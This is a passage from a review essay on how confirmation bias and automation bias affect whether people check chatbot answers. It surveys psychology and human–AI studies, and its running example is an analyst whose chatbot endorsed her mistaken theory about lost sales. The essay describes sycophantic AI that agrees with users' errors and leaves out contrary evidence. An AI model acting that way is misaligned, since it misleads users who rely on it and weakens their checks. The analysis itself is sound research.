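The original experiment's more famous claim, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, has held up badly. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, and had no comparison group that read something else. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. They add that no replication has found polarisation when it measured opinions before and after instead of asking people about the change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, but the polarisation they observed was in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*,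 concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

People reliably judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, but it usually still shifts their beliefs. This is fairly encouraging for chatbot users, because someone who complains about being contradicted may well learn from it anyway.

The original results suggest that the scrutiny itself matters, since participants seem to have needed material to find fault with before they turned against a result. After reading only a study's result, both groups reported moving slightly towards it. Opponents of the death penalty, for instance, reported a shift of 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty after the pro-deterrence result, but a shift of 0.9 points against it once they had read the details and the criticisms.

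Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, timed people as they read arguments, because ratings alone don't show how much work went into them. In their first experiment, 54 students judged 14 short arguments about seven issues. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion, such as that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks killing innocent people. The instructions stressed that students should judge whether the conclusion followed, whether or not they agreed with it. On five of the seven issues, students with strong views spent significantly longer on arguments against their position, and still rated them about half as strong as arguments on their own side.

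The students then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion produced significantly more objections to it than those who agreed. This counts against the simpler explanation that people with different opinions just remember different facts, because they should then spend about as much effort on arguments they agree with as on arguments they disagree with. Edwards and Smith conclude that people deliberately search their memory for ways to undermine an argument when they disagree with its conclusion, but not when they agree.

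That asymmetry was in how the students thought, and they had nothing they could look up. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave people something they could physically check. They told participants that a saliva test would detect an enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the first group got good news and the second got bad news. Those with bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more things in their recent lives that could have affected the result.

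In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. People who disliked the student turned over a few cards and stopped, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News. The analyst similarly stopped searching as soon as they had the answer they wanted.

### Unwelcome or merely unexpected

These experiments tend not to separate doubting a claim because you hope it is false from doubting it because you didn't expect it. The distinction matters for chatbot users. The analyst expected the price rise to be the cause, but she may not have wanted it to be, especially if the price rise was her idea.

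Renner (2004), in *Biased Reasoning*, used real medical results to separate the effect of unwelcome news from that of unexpected news. In a public health screening in Germany, 590 people guessed whether their cholesterol would be high, learned the actual reading, and rated how accurate they thought it was. They repeated this six months later. At the first screening, people who got a high reading doubted it only if they hadn't expected it.

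The second screening added a clue about quality, because a reading that contradicts the previous one deserves some suspicion. People who received bad news, or good news that they had not expected, took this clue into account. People who received good news that they had expected accepted it whether or not it matched their first reading. An answer that is both expected and welcome therefore seems to get the least scrutiny of all, even when there is a visible reason for doubt, and a sycophantic chatbot is well placed to supply such answers. (Renner measured what people believed about the test, and not whether they went to a doctor for another one.)

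Unequal scrutiny can also improve people's reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) used another of Wason's puzzles in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. It has four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides read E, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right cards are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. About one person in five solves it, and most of the others overlook the 7.

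Dawson and colleagues replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with claims that some participants would hate to be true. In the first study, 44 students filled in a questionnaire that labelled them as high or low in emotional "lability", and then tested the claim that everyone with one of these labels died early. Of the students who had that label, 46% chose the right two cards, compared with 10% of the rest. In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes, and 52% of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of everyone else. Testing negative stereotypes about other people did not improve performance.

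The researchers doubt that the threatened students had become better at logic or would have done better on a later puzzle about letters and numbers. The students badly wanted to find an exception, so they looked where one would be. A user whose chatbot has just contradicted her has some of the same motivation, which may be why the analyst in the second version of the story opened the log partly to prove herself right.

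### Hiding the answer until the checks are done

Professional researchers have the same habit, which the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter discuss in *Blind analysis* (2015), an article in *Nature*. Scientists search their code and instruments for faults when a result looks wrong, and tend to stop once it looks right. The faults they fix are real, so the work feels rigorous, but they are less likely to find faults that push a result towards the expected value.

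Suppose a team expects to measure 12, the true value is 10, and their software contains two bugs, one that adds 2 and one that subtracts 2. The first result is 10, which is correct but surprises them, so they look for errors. They find and fix the bug that subtracts 2. Now they get 12, as expected, and they stop looking, even though fixing the bug has made the result less accurate.

MacCoun and Perlmutter recommend blind analysis, which some particle physicists and cosmologists already use. A colleague or a computer program disguises the data, for example by adding a secret number to every measurement or swapping the labels of the groups. The researchers then debug their analysis without knowing whether the result suits them, so they can't check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. They remove the disguise only when they are satisfied with the method, and then accept what they find.

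The analyst could do something similar. A colleague could replace the dates in her daily order figures with random codes, keep the days in sequence, and ask her to mark where the fall begins. She would have to commit to a day before she knew which theory it supported. But this takes more effort than opening the log, and it only helps someone who has already decided to check.

### Omission and commission errors

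Research on automation bias grew out of aviation and process control, where people supervise equipment with a computer's help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Half of them also had a computer that monitored the gauges and signaled when to respond. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

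On a few occasions the computer failed to report an event that the gauges clearly showed. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to only 59%. Missing a problem because an aid did not report it is called an omission error. Students with the computer also made commission errors, which means they followed its wrong advice. When it recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

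The terms have since spread to other professions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies them to clinicians who follow wrong advice from an AI despite having information that contradicts it, or who fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. A single chatbot reply can encourage both kinds of error. The analyst's chatbot, for example, did not mention the question of dates and proposed a discount that would not fix a broken payment page.

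Half the students worked without the computer, so the experiment shows that the computer made people miss events they would otherwise have caught. But the students had no theory about what the gauges would show next, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a computer's agreement with a user's belief affects the user's checking.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, review this research and explain much of it through attention. When a person has several tasks, it makes sense for her to give less attention to one that a machine is already doing well. But each time the machine works, or appears to work, she has a little more reason to look elsewhere. Noticing a failure draws her attention back, but as she checks less often, she notices fewer failures.

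In their account, neither expertise nor simple practice protects people from this. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, list the typical conditions in medicine: a system that has generally been reliable, multitasking, and the end of a shift. They also cite a report that automation bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. A reply that endorses what the user already thinks is probably similar, because it gives her nothing further to do.

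An agreeable chatbot could make the feedback worse, because a user who judges the chatbot by her own expectations counts their shared mistakes as successes. The aircraft experiments did not test this effect, since their computers had no access to the user's opinion.

### Experiments that recorded the checks

Researchers cannot tell from a wrong final answer whether someone failed to check or checked and drew the wrong conclusion. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) therefore recorded participants' checks. Their 24 participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis and a repair plan. Participants could accept these at once or first open displays of the system's readings to check the diagnosis.

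The researchers knew which readings a participant needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could measure complacency as the gap between those readings and the ones the participant opened. Participants generally checked too little. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. Many others who had also checked too little did not follow it, so skipping checks made the error more likely but not certain.

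The experiment also tested a form of training. All participants were warned that the aid might fail, but half also saw it fail during practice, and this half later checked significantly more than those who had only been warned. This suggests that the notices under chatbot windows saying the AI can make mistakes may have limited effect. However, even seeing the aid fail during practice did not reliably prevent people from following the wrong diagnosis.

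Later work with the same kind of simulation gives part of the reason. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that people made commission errors in three ways. Some had not opened all the relevant readings. Some had opened them and noticed the contradiction, but discounted it. Others had opened them without taking in what they showed, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing".

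In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), professional pilots in a flight simulator received a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Many of the pilots who shut the engine down later recalled seeing at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none, so they presumably believed that they had checked.

The concern about AI agreement depends on what counts as checking, because people can look at evidence without testing their belief against it. If the analyst had opened the log after the chatbot praised her theory, she might have glanced at a ragged line sloping down through March and closed it, satisfied. A study that tracked which files she opened would count that as a check. Records of clicks and web visits can therefore overstate how much people verify, and people's own recollections probably overstate it more.

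### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The clearest evidence that expertise does not remove the problem comes from mammography. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

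| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still misjudged more than half the images, even though everything they needed to notice the error was on the screen.

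These numbers compare images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, and do not measure how the same people would have done alone. Part of the 80% may therefore be help from the AI, and the harm from a wrong suggestion is probably smaller than the full 60-point drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes this experiment among nine key studies. It notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies, while randomised trials have found that AI support improves cancer detection in mammography. The review also covers a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

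### When the aid agrees with a mistake

If only confirmation bias were at work, people would stop checking when an answer fit what they believed, whereas with automation bias alone they would stop once the machine had answered, whatever the answer was.

| Situation | Confirmation bias | Automation bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aid agrees with the user's mistake | No check, the error stays | No check, the error stays |
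| The aid rightly contradicts the user's mistake | The user checks, perhaps hoping to prove the aid wrong | No check, the user accepts the correction |
| The aid wrongly contradicts a correct belief | The user checks and probably keeps her belief | No check, the user adopts the error |
| The user has no belief beforehand | No prediction | No check, the user adopts whatever the aid says |

When the aid contradicts the user, confirmation bias inclines her to trust her own belief and automation bias inclines her to trust the aid, so someone prone to both might check about as much as a careful person would. When the aid agrees with a mistake, both biases discourage checking, and nothing in the situation counteracts them. This is also the only case in which an experimenter can't tell which bias is at work by watching the user. To separate them, the experimenter has to remove the aid or have it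 disagree. If automation bias is responsible, the user should check more when she works alone. If confirmation bias is responsible, she should check no more alone than with an aid that agrees, but should start checking when the aid contradicts her.

Writers on medical AI sometimes consider this case. Challen and colleagues give the example of a busy clinician who stops considering alternatives because a usually dependable AI agrees with the diagnosis, but they cite no experiment in which this happened. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence, and verify any disagreement. That would protect them well against commission errors, but it also amounts to checking only when the AI disagrees with them.

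For practical reasons, the classic experiments did not test what happens when a machine agrees with a person's mistaken belief. Automation researchers want to show that the machine caused an error, so they prefer tasks that people would otherwise get right. If someone was already wrong and the machine agreed, researchers can't tell from her final error whether the machine influenced her. Researchers who study confirmation bias want everyone to see the same evidence, so that any difference in scrutiny must come from the person. A source that adapts to each participant's opinion would spoil that comparison.

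It is also hard to study what happens when an AI agrees with a user's mistake. The experimenter has to record what people think before they see the advice, which Dratsch and colleagues did not do, and then needs enough of them to be wrong. If a radiologist working alone would misjudge one mammogram in five, the 12 images with wrong suggestions would include only two or three that she would have misjudged anyway. Even those would count only if the AI happened to suggest the same wrong rating.

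## Studies of AI recommendations that match the user's first judgment

Many experiments on AI advice record what people think before they see the advice. Researchers mostly use these records to study what happens when the AI contradicts someone, so they have learned much less about agreement. The studies that look at agreement mainly show how it affects people's trust in an AI, with less evidence on whether it reduces their checking.

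### How experiments measure reliance

In the standard design, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Psychologists also use this design to study advice from other people. For numerical answers, a common measure of the advice's influence is

weight given to advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose the analyst first blames the price rise for 15 of the 20 percentage points of lost sales, the chatbot says 10, and she settles on 12. She has moved three of the five points toward the chatbot's answer, so the weight is 0.6. If the chatbot had also said 15 and she had kept her answer, the formula would divide zero by zero, so it cannot measure the influence of advice that matches what she already thought.

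Yes/no questions have the same problem. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, measure reliance partly by the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the participant's final answer matches the model's. This measure leaves out every case in which the participant and the model agreed from the start.

| First answer | AI's answer | If the participant keeps her answer | If she switches |
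| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | She rightly resists | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | She is rightly corrected |
| Right | Right | Not counted | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | Not counted |

The last row describes the analyst's situation. She accepted a wrong output, which is overreliance by definition, but a count of switches would not include her case because the output matched her first judgment.

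This can make a sycophantic AI look safer than an independent one. Suppose the user from the yes/no model, who is right 70% of the time, consults a chatbot that would be right 90% of the time by itself. If the chatbot answers independently, she could switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 7 of every 100 questions. That number falls to 3.5 if the chatbot adopts her answer in half of their disagreements, and to zero if it always does. A researcher who counted only harmful switches would therefore see overreliance fall as sycophancy rose, even though the number of questions they both get wrong would rise from 3 to 16.5 to 30.

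Lu and Yin also use a broader measure, the share of all final answers that match the model's. This measure includes shared mistakes, but people almost never change an answer that an AI has just confirmed (1.2% of the time in the diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues). Someone who checks carefully and finds no mistake therefore gets the same score as someone who doesn't check at all. To tell them apart, researchers need to record how people check, such as which sources they open.

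### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Lu and Yin mainly studied how people decide how much to rely on a model without being told its accuracy. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each of 30 cases, they read 22 facts about the pair, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final prediction. They never learned which predictions were right.

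In the first 20 cases, people in a pilot study had felt confident and had mostly given the same answer. That popular answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. The researchers scripted three models, which agreed with the popular answer in 40%, 70% and 100% of these cases. Each model was right in 14 cases, so the models differed only in which cases they got wrong.

The model that always agreed with the majority also made all six of the majority's mistakes. Its agreement had a diagnostic value of 1, so it was no evidence that the majority was right. The model that agreed least did so in eight cases, and the majority was right in all eight. It disagreed with all six of the majority's mistakes, but also with six of the majority's correct judgments. If participants had wanted a second opinion on their own judgment, this was by far the better model.

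Participants relied more on an AI model that agreed with them. In the last ten cases, which people found hard, all three models made the same predictions. Participants who had worked with the most agreeable model switched to its answer significantly more often than those who had worked with the least agreeable one, a medium-sized difference of about half a standard deviation. They tended to rely more on the agreeable model both when its advice was right and when it was wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, although the models were equally accurate.

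In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers also told participants after the first 20 cases how accurate the model had been, which was either 50% or 80%. From then on, participants relied more on the accurate models, and how often a model had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. People seem to use agreement as a substitute for information about accuracy, and to stop when they get that information. Chatbot users rarely get it for the kind of question they ask.

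In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were when the model agreed with them and when it disagreed. People relied on the model less after it disagreed with them on cases they felt sure about, but only if it had mostly agreed with them on other cases they felt sure about. If its agreement had come mostly on cases they were unsure of, these disagreements made no difference to their reliance.

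Lu and Yin warn that people may trust a model more because it shares their biases, and reject a model that could have corrected them. Their experiments show that agreement gives a model more influence later, when it and the user disagree. For example, an analyst whose chatbot has agreed with her for months may be quicker to believe it when it wrongly contradicts her. The experiments do not show that agreement reduces checking, because participants could not look anything up.

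### Police officers, psychologists and civil servants

People with professional experience have more reason to trust their own first judgment. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts how offenders will flee. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and in each case chose between two locations to help close off the area. The system's recommendation either matched or contradicted the officer's professional intuition, and came with or without an explanation.

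Officers trusted AI recommendations more, and were more likely to follow them, when the recommendations matched their intuition. The researchers conclude that the officers showed confirmation bias rather than simply deferring to the AI. The trust ratings are more informative than how often officers followed the recommendations, because an officer who chose the recommended location might have chosen it anyway.

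Explanations did not affect the officers' trust. Selten and colleagues had designed them to be simple and to show why the system recommended one location over the other, the kind of explanation earlier research had found most persuasive. They point out that officers may catch an AI's errors by trusting their own judgment, but that for the same reason a fair and accurate AI may fail to correct an officer's bias. If the officer's intuition and the recommendation are both wrong, neither corrects the other.

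Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) report a similar pattern among psychologists in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*. In their study, an AI made triage recommendations about how urgently and where to refer patients. The psychologists trusted a recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their own judgment.

The evidence is more mixed in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023). They use "selective adherence" to mean following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. In one of their Dutch experiments, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, but they did this just as much when the advice came from a human expert. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found no selective adherence.

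Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more careful. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that discriminated against some families receiving childcare benefits, and the affair was in the news shortly before the experiment. If this explanation is right, people can learn to be wary of advice that fits their preconceptions. However, advice that fits a stereotype may not match a civil servant's own first answer, since he or she may reject the stereotype.

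### Flawed reasons for a verdict people accept

When an AI gives reasons for its answer, the user can check them for mistakes even without another source. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice such mistakes. It used moral questions because readers usually have some intuition about the answer but cannot easily look it up.

Each of 800 online workers saw one image with a short text describing a situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind it. The researchers started with sound reasoning and damaged some of it by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar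 judgments.

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants were worst at noticing a missing step. Since 15.5% of them reported an error even in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing too. This matters for sycophancy, because the main fault in the first chatbot's reply to the analyst was also something missing, the question about dates. A reader can point to a contradiction on the page, but to notice a gap she has to think of what should have been there. (In some cases, participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating.)

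People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −.29, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Park and colleagues describe users as overlooking flaws when they agree with the outcome, but say their findings do not show that agreement makes users less attentive.

Spotting a contradiction gives someone a reason to reject the verdict, so noticing errors could have reduced agreement rather than the reverse. The type of error may also account for part of the correlation, since contradictions and invented details were easier to notice and also reduced agreement more. The researchers asked about errors first and agreement afterwards, and did not record what participants thought before they read the AI's reasoning.

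A stronger test would first record each participant's own verdict, then randomly assign them equally flawed reasoning for or against it. Edwards and Smith ran a similar test with short written arguments and found that people spent longer on arguments against their position. The same is probably true of an AI's arguments, but the moral judgment study does not show this.

People who missed an error averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who reported the error averaged 3.30 for agreement and only 1.99 for trust.

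The researchers also added either hedges such as "perhaps" or confident words such as "definitely" to the explanations. Participants reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations and 41% of the confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. A confident tone may therefore make people scrutinize an explanation less without making the verdict more convincing, and this would not show up in their trust ratings.

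### Trust in the AI and use of the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people evidence they could check, which is closer to the analyst's order log. The 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled each claim true or false and said how certain it was. It was wrong about four of the eight. Participants could open two short documents containing the evidence behind the AI's verdict, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

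People who expressed more trust in the AI reported using the evidence less often (r = −.29). The correlation is fairly weak, with differences in trust accounting for about 8% of the variation in reported use, and it doesn't show that trust caused people to use the evidence less.

It is also unclear whether low trust led to checking or checking lowered trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another said that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the evidence, which suggests that checking lowered trust. Participants rated their trust at the end, after seeing an AI that was wrong half of the time, and those who read the evidence had a better chance of noticing how often it was wrong.

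Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study and also compares individual decisions. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% of the time when they did not. Again, either the evidence changed their minds or they consulted it more when they already had doubts.

The study's randomised comparison gives a firmer result. Two groups saw the AI's verdict with a written explanation, and the third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty. In the third group, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations, so the explanations led people to open fewer documents. The explanations did not significantly increase the number of wrong verdicts people accepted, perhaps because they quoted the relevant evidence.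 This may not hold for explanations that leave out evidence against the verdict.

Warren and colleagues did not ask participants for a first opinion, and told them to set aside their existing beliefs about the claims. The results therefore concern trust in an AI in general, and cannot show whether people open fewer documents when its verdict matches their own view. Adding one question about participants' own opinions before the AI's verdict would have let the study test directly whether people check only when the AI disagrees with them.

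### Whether people learn without feedback

A user might still find out over time that an AI is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how much this depends on someone telling the user the right answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, and answered each of the five again.

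The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often people changed their minds. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not.

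| Persuaded in the fifth conversation | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure of first answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of first answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Sure of a correct first answer, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of a correct first answer, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, participants relied much less on the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. The 10-point gap is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that people preferred the worse assistant, but they did not take its record into account. The rates in the last two rows are also worrying because those participants started with a correct answer and an average confidence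 of 95%, and both assistants were arguing for a false one.

Lu and Yin's results suggest an explanation. In the first four conversations, every assistant argued for the participant's own answer twice and against it twice. Participants had been confident about all four questions but wrong about two. The good assistant agreed with their two right answers, and the bad one agreed with their two wrong answers. Anyone who judged the assistants by how often they agreed would have rated them equally. Jones and colleagues make a similar point and note that this balance may have removed a cue that helped people recognise good advisors in earlier research.

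Participants had some ability to detect falsehoods. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer, and 48% when it argued for a false one. But people who had resisted a false argument did not become more sceptical of the assistant afterwards. The researchers suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

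In a fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person instead of a language model. In the first conversation, the models persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with them, and the human advisors persuaded 50%. A model with a perfect record became little or no more persuasive in later conversations. Trust in the models seems to start high and fall if people learn of mistakes, so a user who never gets feedback may keep her initial trust.

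Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or hard to interpret. If the analyst offers the discount and sales stay low in April, she could decide that the discount was too small. She would then mistake the chatbot's error for a problem with how she carried out its plan.

As is usual in this research, the persuasion scores in these experiments also leave out cases in which the assistant endorsed the participant's existing answer, because there was nobody to persuade. In two of its first four conversations, the assistant that was always wrong endorsed a wrong answer that the participant was sure of. These are among the closest cases in this research to the analyst's own. The researchers report one relevant figure. When the assistant in the third experiment argued for the participant's own answer, confidence in that answer fell by eight points on average, so the assistant's support did not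 generally make people surer. However, confidence had started at about 87%, which left little room for it to rise, and the figure combines right answers with wrong ones.

Each assistant argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned to it, so none of them was sycophantic. A sycophantic assistant would have agreed with all four confident answers, including the two wrong ones. Participants who judged it by how often it agreed with them would have rated it above the assistant that was always right, which had twice told them they were wrong.

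## What users say and do in practice

In ordinary use, researchers don't control whether a chatbot agrees with the user, so they rely on interviews, surveys, online forums and records of conversations to learn whether people check its answers only when it disagrees with them. Interviewees often describe checking only after a disagreement, but surveys suggest that many people also check when the stakes are high, and that some always check or never do.

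### When the answer matches expectations

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training about four uses of AI: setting a house price, predicting diabetes, driving a car and identifying birds. Participants chose among cards showing different kinds of explanation, such as the most important factors or a set of similar cases. The researchers asked some of them what they would want if the AI's prediction did or didn't match their own expectation.

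When the AI's price prediction was unexpected, most participants wanted to know why. One wanted to look at similar houses and judge the price again, and a few would have asked for a second opinion or gone to a human expert. But some who felt sure of their own judgment would have lost trust in the AI and looked no further, so users don't always check their beliefs even when an AI contradicts them.

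Participants were less interested in explanations when the prediction matched their expectation. Some said they would have stopped at the prediction, and one said they might "not even waste my time" on the reasons behind it.

A few participants still wanted an explanation. One, imagining selling a house, wanted reasons to show a buyer who complained about the price. Another, imagining a predicted diabetes risk of 80%, wanted to know which parts of her health record mattered most so that she could change her habits. Neither was checking whether the prediction was wrong. Like the house seller, the analyst might have asked for an explanation to show someone else, in her note to management.

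The interviews asked about imagined situations, so they are better evidence of when people become curious than of what they would do about it. An explanation from the AI is also the model's own output, so reading one counts as checking only if the reader compares it with something else.

*Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found that people who get their news from chatbots tended to verify an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or the stakes were high. They disagreed on the best way to verify and took the presence of linked sources as a sign of accuracy. Past mistakes had not put them off using chatbots. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, similarly says of news users, "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect."

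If high stakes also prompt checks, people will catch some of the mistakes a chatbot endorses. But a mistaken belief can hide how much is at stake. The analyst blamed the price rise, so she thought the worst she risked was an unnecessary discount, unaware that customers still couldn't pay.

### What prompts a check, according to surveys

Respondents to a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) rated the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false". This habit is close to checking only when the AI disagrees with the user, since an answer can seem obviously false only to someone who already believes otherwise. The average rating was 3.12, where 3 is neutral, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so a good number of respondents agreed with the statement and a good number disagreed. Separately, 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to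 double-check.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what a model told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. One participant was more likely to check when an error would do more harm, when they didn't know enough to judge the answer themselves, and when the answer seemed illogical. Only the last of these conditions depends on the answer itself, and a reply that repeats a user's own theory will rarely seem illogical to that user.

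Other people decide whether to check an answer by the type of content. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verified factual content, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% output for work. Many had learned to do this from errors they had caught, mostly faulty mathematics and invented references. A rule like "always check numbers" protects people even when the chatbot agrees with them. But people learn such rules from mistakes they notice, and they seldom notice the ones they share with the chatbot.

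All these figures probably overstate how much people check. Respondents can remember checks they made, or considered and skipped, but not checks that never occurred to them. The analyst never thought of opening the log, but she did read the note and correct a sentence or two, so she could honestly say that she always verifies output for work.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Asking about particular tasks reduces this problem. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically during 59% of them. One participant had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and explained why they hadn't thought critically by saying, "I just never thought about it".

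Lee and colleagues counted activities such as refining a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email as critical thinking, so the 59% does not measure how often people checked the AI's output. About a third of the participants (114) mentioned comparing output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned looking at the sources the AI had cited. The researchers had shown everyone examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have encouraged people to report it.

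People reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds of critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds. This may not have protected the analyst, because being confident in her theory is different from being confident that she could do the analysis well.

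When participants explained why they had thought critically, 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes, 74 the quality of their work and 13 improving their skills. Lee and colleagues did not list contradiction by the AI as a separate reason. This is only weak evidence that contradiction doesn't matter, because people who are asked why they did something tend to give a purpose and may leave out what prompted it. Some of those who mentioned quality had found the output too generic or unsuited to their job, so it had in a sense failed to meet their expectations. In the 40% of tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the user may have had no belief for the AI to contradict.

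The records of web visits that Yazan and colleagues collected also suggest that participants who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to verify its answers elsewhere, especially on websites that did not use AI. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more, but it helped them get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

Lu and Yin found that people come to rely more on a model that has agreed with them. Agreement may therefore indirectly reduce checking, even of surprising answers. No study has yet followed users long enough to test this, and the link between trust and checking is only a correlation.

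### Users who notice sycophancy

Some users realise that a chatbot is agreeing with them too readily. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how these users say they notice it. The researchers searched the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy and found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They then read a selection for recurring themes.

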